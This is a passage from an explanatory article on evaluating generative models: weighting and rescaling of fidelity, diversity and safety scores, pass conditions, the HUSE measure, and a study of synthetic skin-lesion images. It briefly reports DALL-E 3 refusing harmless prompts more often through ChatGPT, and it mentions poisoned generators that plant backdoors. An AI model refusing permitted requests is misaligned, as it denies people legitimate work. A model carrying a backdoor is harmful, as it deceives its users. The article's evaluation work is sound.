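| C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.650 | 0.770 | **0.830** |

B scores highest with equal weights, and A scores highest with weights of 0.6 for fidelity and 0.2 each for diversity and safety. Moving 0.1 of the weight from safety to diversity then puts C first, although it mishandles four out of five risky prompts. The weights determine how much of a gain in one quality makes up for a loss in another. With a weight of 0.6 on fidelity and 0.1 on safety, a gain of 0.01 in fidelity offsets a loss of 0.06 in safety. Under these weights, C gains 0.15 over A from better fidelity and diversity, and loses only 0.075 from much worse safety.

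Equal weights aren't a safe default either, because the result also depends on the scales. FID has no upper limit, so an evaluator has to rescale it before averaging it with anything else. One common method gives the worst model in each column 0 and the best 1. For this table, the averages are then 0.60 for A, 0.56 for B and 0.67 for C, so the unsafe model, C, wins. The rescaling makes a gap of 0.25 in fidelity count as much as a gap of 0.75 in safety.

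Economists have the same problem with indices of national wellbeing. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) compared an even set of scores with a very uneven one that had the same ordinary average. One index that penalises unevenness gave the uneven set 90% of the even set's score on its usual scale of 70 to 130. Shifting the scale to start at zero reduced this to 62%.

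Other formulas don't remove the problem. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, lowers the result more when one score is very low. But with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it still puts C first, at 0.77. Ranking models by their worst score puts B first, because its lowest score is 0.70. Under that rule, a model with 0.71 on all three criteria would beat B despite being much less safe.

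The choice of formula matters less when the scores agree. *FinTrace* (2026) scored 13 language models on nine measures of how well they use software tools for financial tasks. Dropping any one measure, or replacing the mean with the median, never swapped more than one pair of models in the ranking. But *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) ranked 54 language models on ten tests, first by each model's average result and then by its weakest. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, yet their top fives had no model in common. Fidelity, diversity and safety often conflict, so a ranking that combines them is likely to be sensitive to the formula.

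An overall preference score can also favour unsafe models, even if it uses no explicit weights. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked medical language models by which answers evaluators preferred. It then penalised violations of clinical safety, and several more cautious models rose while some persuasive but clinically weaker ones fell. The new order isn't definitive, because the models weren't all tested on the same tasks.

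### Pass conditions before rankings

A minimum score of 0.8 for safety removes C whatever the weights are. This suggests a procedure in which an evaluator should:

1. state the use, including the sampling settings and who could be harmed
2. set pass conditions for safety and copying
3. compare the models that pass on a Pareto front
4. report error bars
5. test the remaining candidates on the actual task.

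The conditions a model must meet depend on its use. A set of artificial patient records needs a strict limit on near-copies, while a generator of wallpaper patterns may need only a loose one. Evaluators should set the limits before seeing any scores, so that they aren't tempted to choose limits that a favourite model meets.

A safety judgement usually needs several conditions, because a model can do well on privacy and badly on gender skew, as Show-o did. A limit on harmful output should be paired with a limit on refusals of harmless requests. Copying may also need more than one measure. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) filtered artificial records at increasingly strict thresholds and found that its privacy measures did not always agree. Moderate filtering mostly did no harm, but the strictest filtering could reduce fidelity.

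The safety score is itself an average, so it can hide bad cases. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) offers a stricter score that counts only a model's worst response to each test item across several conditions. If a model handles an item safely under nine conditions and dangerously under the tenth, the average is 0.9 and the worst-case score is 0. The worst-case score is more suitable when someone can keep trying until an attack works.

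A model should pass only if the whole confidence interval for its score meets the limit. If B handled 90 of 100 risky prompts safely, the 95% confidence interval starts at about 0.83, above the limit of 0.8. If B handled 18 of only 20 prompts safely, the interval starts at about 0.70, so the result is inconclusive.

With C eliminated, A has better fidelity and B has better diversity, so neither dominates. Let w be the weight on fidelity and 1 − w the weight on diversity. A scores 0.4 + 0.5w and B scores 0.7 for any w, so A scores higher when w is above 0.6. The evaluator can report that A is the better choice for anyone who values fidelity more than one and a half times as much as diversity. This is more useful than a ranking based on weights that the reader may not share.

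Uncertainty in the scores can make that boundary uncertain too. If each score is uncertain by 0.05, the gap between the two models on each criterion is uncertain by about 0.07. At the extremes, the weight at which the choice switches could be as low as 0.46 or as high as 0.74. The error bars should include variation between training runs where the evaluator can measure it, because it can be larger than the variation between samples.

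Pass conditions also have a drawback. With a limit of 0.8, scores of 0.79 and 0.81 get opposite verdicts while 0.81 and 0.99 get the same one, so the evaluator should publish the scores as well as the verdicts. But pass conditions can reject every candidate when all are unfit for use, whereas an average always produces a winner. No current metric of fidelity or diversity supports such an absolute verdict, so any limit on these should at least refer to the score of a second set of real data. If several metrics suit the application, Räisä and colleagues advise computing all of them to see whether the conclusions agree.

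### HUSE, an early combined measure

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) combines human ratings with a model's own probabilities in a measure called Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation (HUSE). People can recognise a bad sentence, but they can't tell from single sentences that a model never writes certain good ones. The model's probabilities can show this.

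It approximates an ideal test. Mix equal numbers of human and generated sentences, let the best possible classifier guess the source of each, and double its error rate:

ideal score = 2 × lowest possible error rate

The score is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. In the animal example, the model that draws a quarter cats, a quarter dogs and half birds scores 0.75, because the best classifier is wrong 37.5% of the time. The model that draws half cats, half dogs and no birds also scores 0.75, so even the ideal score doesn't distinguish these two faults.

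Hashimoto and colleagues proved that the best classifier for telling human sentences from a model's needs only two numbers for each sentence, its probability in human text and its probability under the model. It guesses the source with the higher probability. Nobody knows the probability in human text, so they estimated it by asking 20 online workers to rate how typical each sentence was, from 1 to 5. For a set of Reddit comments, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of the sentence's frequency.

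In the main experiments they took 100 human and 100 generated sentences for each task. They described each sentence by its average rating and its log probability under the model, divided by its length. A simple classifier then guessed each sentence's source from its 16 nearest neighbours, and twice the error rate was the HUSE score. Repeating the calculation with only the ratings gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. Any further drop when the probabilities are added counts as a loss of diversity:

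HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q

These are the results for two tasks at two temperatures, where a lower temperature makes the model choose probable words more often:

| Task | Temperature | HUSE | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| Chat replies | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.57 |

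Lowering the temperature for headlines made the output as a whole much easier to tell from human writing, as measured by HUSE, because the model rarely wrote the less predictable headlines that people write. For example, it was very unlikely to produce the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office". An evaluator who relied on the ratings would still have chosen the lower temperature.

But the combined score doesn't show whether a model lacks quality or diversity. Headlines at temperature 1.0 and chat replies at 0.7 have similar HUSE scores, 0.53 and 0.49, although the headlines are varied and often poor while the replies are good and much less varied. Other combined measures have the same problem. *CADMA* notes that a better FID could come from better fidelity, better diversity or both, and that a bad Feature Likelihood Divergence could come from poor fidelity, poor diversity or copying.

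HUSE scores tend to be too high, because imperfect ratings give the classifier less information than the true probabilities would. A low score therefore shows that the model differs from human writing, but a high score doesn't prove that it matches. With 200 sentences, a score near 0.5 has a margin of roughly 0.12 either way, and even that precision took 4,000 ratings for each model and setting. HUSE also needs the model's probabilities, so it can't evaluate a GAN or a service that returns only text. It doesn't measure safety either, so a model that matched abusive human reference text would score well.

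### What outputs alone can show

HUSE needs probabilities, which conflicts with the model-agnostic, end-to-end scheme that Wang and colleagues wanted. The main reason to require only outputs is that it makes different kinds of models easier to compare. Normalising flows, VAEs and GANs differ in what likelihood they offer, but an evaluator can score samples from all three in the same way. Customers and journalists often have only the outputs to work with.

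End-to-end tests can catch failures that appear only in use. Aiken and colleagues found that a poisoned generator could have a normal FID and still put a backdoor in a classifier trained on its images. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, DALL-E 3 refused harmless prompts much more often through ChatGPT than through its API, so testing only the API would have underestimated how often ChatGPT refused such prompts.

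However, a successful end-to-end test doesn't make the other tests unnecessary. The entry that won the competition for artificial intensive-care records did well on such a test but was only a noisy copy of real patients' records. A failed test doesn't show whether the generator, the filter or the classifier was at fault. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* argues that researchers already rely too much on downstream performance and should examine the generated data directly.

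Some faults are also invisible in ordinary outputs. A model may have stored training images that never appear among its samples, and a backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. Here is what each kind of test requires:

| Question | Access to the model | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are samples realistic and varied? | Outputs | Real examples and an encoder |
| How well does it predict new data? | Probabilities, or a bound on them | Held-out data |
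| Does it copy? | Outputs | Training data, and held-out data as a baseline |
| Has it stored images that it rarely produces? | The network itself | Training images and unseen images |
| Is its output harmful or skewed? | Outputs | Prompts, a classifier or raters, and a target |
| Has poisoning shifted its answers on a topic? | Outputs | Expert answers |
| Does it have a backdoor? | Ideally the network itself | The trigger, or training data and provenance records |
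| Is it useful for the task? | Outputs | The task, and real data to test on |

A test that works with any architecture may still need more than the model's outputs. Alaa and colleagues' authenticity score, for example, compares each sample with the training data, which an outsider may not have.

Each of these metrics also depends on its domain. Räisä and colleagues point out that, unless everyone uses the same encoder, every choice made in designing and training one is in effect a setting of the metric. Alaa and colleagues train an encoder on the real data, so their method works for both images and patient records, but two evaluators who train different encoders may get different scores. A shared encoder such as Inception avoids this problem but may suit the data poorly.

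An evaluator can use output-only tests to compare models of different types and ask developers for further access to check the pass conditions. If the developer won't provide the training data or the network, the report should list copying or backdoors, respectively, as untested. Treating a missing result as a pass would reward developers for withholding access.

### A worked case: artificial skin lesions

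*Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh, November 2026) shows how these choices work out on a real task. The study examines which generated images help a classifier recognise seven kinds of skin lesion. It used 8,012 real training photographs, including 5,364 of ordinary moles but only 92 of the rarest lesion, dermatofibroma.

They trained a diffusion model on these photographs and generated images at four stages of its training and four levels of guidance. Each of the 16 configurations produced 17,217 images, for a total of 275,472. They then tested 16 metrics by using each one to select 8,012 images with the same mix of lesions as the real set. Twelve of the metrics score images one by one, so for these they took the top-scoring images of each kind of lesion. The other four compare whole sets, so for each of these they drew images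 at random from the configuration that scored best.

For each selection, the researchers trained the last layer of Swin-B, an existing image classifier, using only the generated images, and tested it on 2,003 real photographs. They measured performance by

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

where P is the share of the classifier's positive answers that are correct and R is the share of real cases that it finds. A classifier with P = 0.5 and R = 0.8 scores 0.71, while one with the two values swapped scores 0.54, because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. These are some of the averages over the seven kinds of lesion:

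| How the training images were chosen | Average F2 |
|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 0.542 |
| FID with Inception features | 0.511 |
| Similarity to the average real image of the same kind | 0.500 |
| FID or KID with DINOv2 features | 0.485 |
| At random from all configurations | 0.475 |
| Smallest distance to real images | 0.454 |
| BRISQUE, a score for natural-looking images | 0.312 |
| Largest distance to other generated images | 0.248 |

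FID with Inception features was the best guide, although Inception was trained on everyday photographs and its scores often disagree with human judgement. All four metrics that compare whole sets did better than random selection, while 11 of the 12 that score single images did worse. Alaa and colleagues also found that FID ranked four generators of artificial COVID-19 records more accurately than precision, density or coverage did. The worst selection consisted of the images farthest from other generated images. Many of these were probably failures, since a distorted image is also unlike the rest.

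The comparison has two weaknesses. The four set-level metrics chose only three different configurations, and the researchers never tested one picked at random. Any single configuration might have done better than a mixture that included images from early in training. They also trained only one classifier for each single-image metric, so small differences mean little. The standard deviation between random selections was 0.021, so chance could explain the 0.454 but not the 0.248.

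The averages also hid large differences between lesion types, and no metric was best for all of them. For vascular lesions, FID's selection scored 0.680 and random selection 0.548. For dermatofibroma, FID's selection scored 0.137 and random selection 0.156, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues therefore combined 15 of the metrics, weighting them separately for each kind of lesion according to how well each metric had worked. They added a safety rule that removed any image too similar to a training photograph. They measured similarity by the cosine similarity of the two images' DINOv2 features, which is 1 for an exact copy, and chose the limits using pairs of real photographs of the same lesion as stand-ins for copies.

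The final test used 1,512 real photographs that had played no part in the choices. The researchers added 8,012 generated images to the real training set and repeated each method 30 times. They also repeated the process with a second classifier, ResNet-50, which got its own metric weights:

| Images added to the real photographs | Average F2, Swin-B | Average F2, ResNet-50 | Distance to nearest training image |
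|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0.558 | – |
| Random | 0.556 | 0.547 | 0.164 |
| Chosen by FID | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.116 |
| Combined metrics, limit 0.99 | 0.584 | – | 0.115 |
| Combined metrics, limit 0.97 | 0.584 | 0.552 | 0.115 |
| Combined metrics, limit 0.90 | 0.586 | – | 0.144 |

With Swin-B, the combined metrics beat FID by about 0.015, a small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. They gave no benefit with ResNet-50, and neither did generated images in general. An end-to-end result can therefore depend on a component unrelated to the generator.

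The safety rule did not produce the gain over FID, since a limit of 0.99 removed no images and a limit of 0.97 removed only seven. A limit of 0.90 removed 36,929 images (13.4%) and moved the selected images away from the training set without measurably changing average F2. But only 0.7% of the pairs of real photographs above 0.90 showed the same lesion, so the rule mostly removed images with an ordinary resemblance to training images. At 0.97, 96% of the pairs above the limit showed the same lesion, but 90% of all same-lesion pairs fell below it. Copies from a diffusion model may also look different from a second photograph of a lesion.

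Kumarasinghe and colleagues describe every selected set as less safe than random selection, because each was closer to the training images. This probably overstates the risk. The sets chosen by FID or by the combined metrics were no closer to the training images than held-out real photographs, which the generator had never seen and which had an average distance of 0.115. Random selection was farther away partly because it included poor images from early in training. At least one of its 30 repeats also included the generated image closest to any training photograph, with a similarity of 0.981. A good average distance does not rule out cases like this, but a limit on each image removes them.

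The average F2 may also hide a drawback of the strictest limit. For melanoma, the most dangerous of the seven lesion types, the F2 was 0.522 with FID's selection and 0.495 with the combined metrics at a limit of 0.90. This was one of 28 comparisons on individual lesion types, and about one in 40 such comparisons would look this convincing by chance. Still, the combined metrics did slightly worse than FID on melanoma at all four limits tested. A clinic that cares most about melanoma should set a separate condition for it and test it on more cases.

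### When a decision needs one number

Pass conditions can still be used when a company has to choose one model to release, or when an automatic search over thousands of settings needs a number to maximise. The search can discard settings that fail and maximise one criterion among the rest, such as diversity among models with a safety score of at least 0.8 and a fidelity score of at least 0.65. In the opening example, this rule chooses B. The rule still involves value judgements, but as explicit limits that a reader can check.

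Readers may also want a summary. The OECD, an international organisation that publishes composite indexes of government policy, defends them as easier to interpret than a trend across many separate indicators. It also warns that users often misinterpret them because it is unclear how the numbers arise. A published formula helps with this, and so does letting readers change the weights. The dashboard in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* combines a safety score s with a capability score c, both out of 100:

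score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Higher capability lowers a model's score, and the reader sets the weight on capability, w. If w is 0, a model with a safety of 90 and a capability of 70 beats one with a safety of 70 and a capability of 40, by 90 to 70. If w is 0.5, the first model loses by 52 to 65. Readers can see that the ranking depends on w by changing it.

A single public ranking creates two further problems. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that models already near the top could often change their rank by improving on relatively few tasks, so developers have a reason to train for those tasks. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) found that a leaderboard for predictions from tables of data could reward a model that was consistently decent but not the best on any dataset. Such a ranking can overlook the best model for a particular use.

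### Keeping the cost down

Full testing can take a lot of computation. The skin-lesion study trained more than 500 classifiers with Swin-B alone, although it limited the computation for each one by training only the last layer. Most evaluators can get by with much less testing, because that study also had to find out which metrics worked.

Starting with the tests that take the least work saves the most effort, because a model that fails a pass condition needs no further testing. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of a model's outputs are harmful can start with 299 random outputs. If none is harmful, the model passes. If any is, the evaluator can reject the model or, if they planned for this in advance, use a larger sample with a slightly different limit on failures.

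The number of repeats needed can also depend on how large a difference matters. Given the variation in the skin-lesion study, having an 80% chance of detecting a gain in F2 takes about 25 classifiers per method if the gain is 0.015, and about five if it is 0.04. For human ratings, Hashimoto and colleagues found that 50 test examples were often enough. They also found that ten raters were enough when a model's output was easy to recognise, but that headlines needed more than 20 raters.

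Some costs don't shrink this way. Random prompts are very unlikely to find a rare trigger, and expert answers about patients are expensive even when only a few models are tested. How much to spend depends on the harm a mistake could do. A designer choosing a generator for background textures can reasonably skip most of these tests. A hospital shouldn't release synthetic patient records if it can't afford to check whether they copy real ones.
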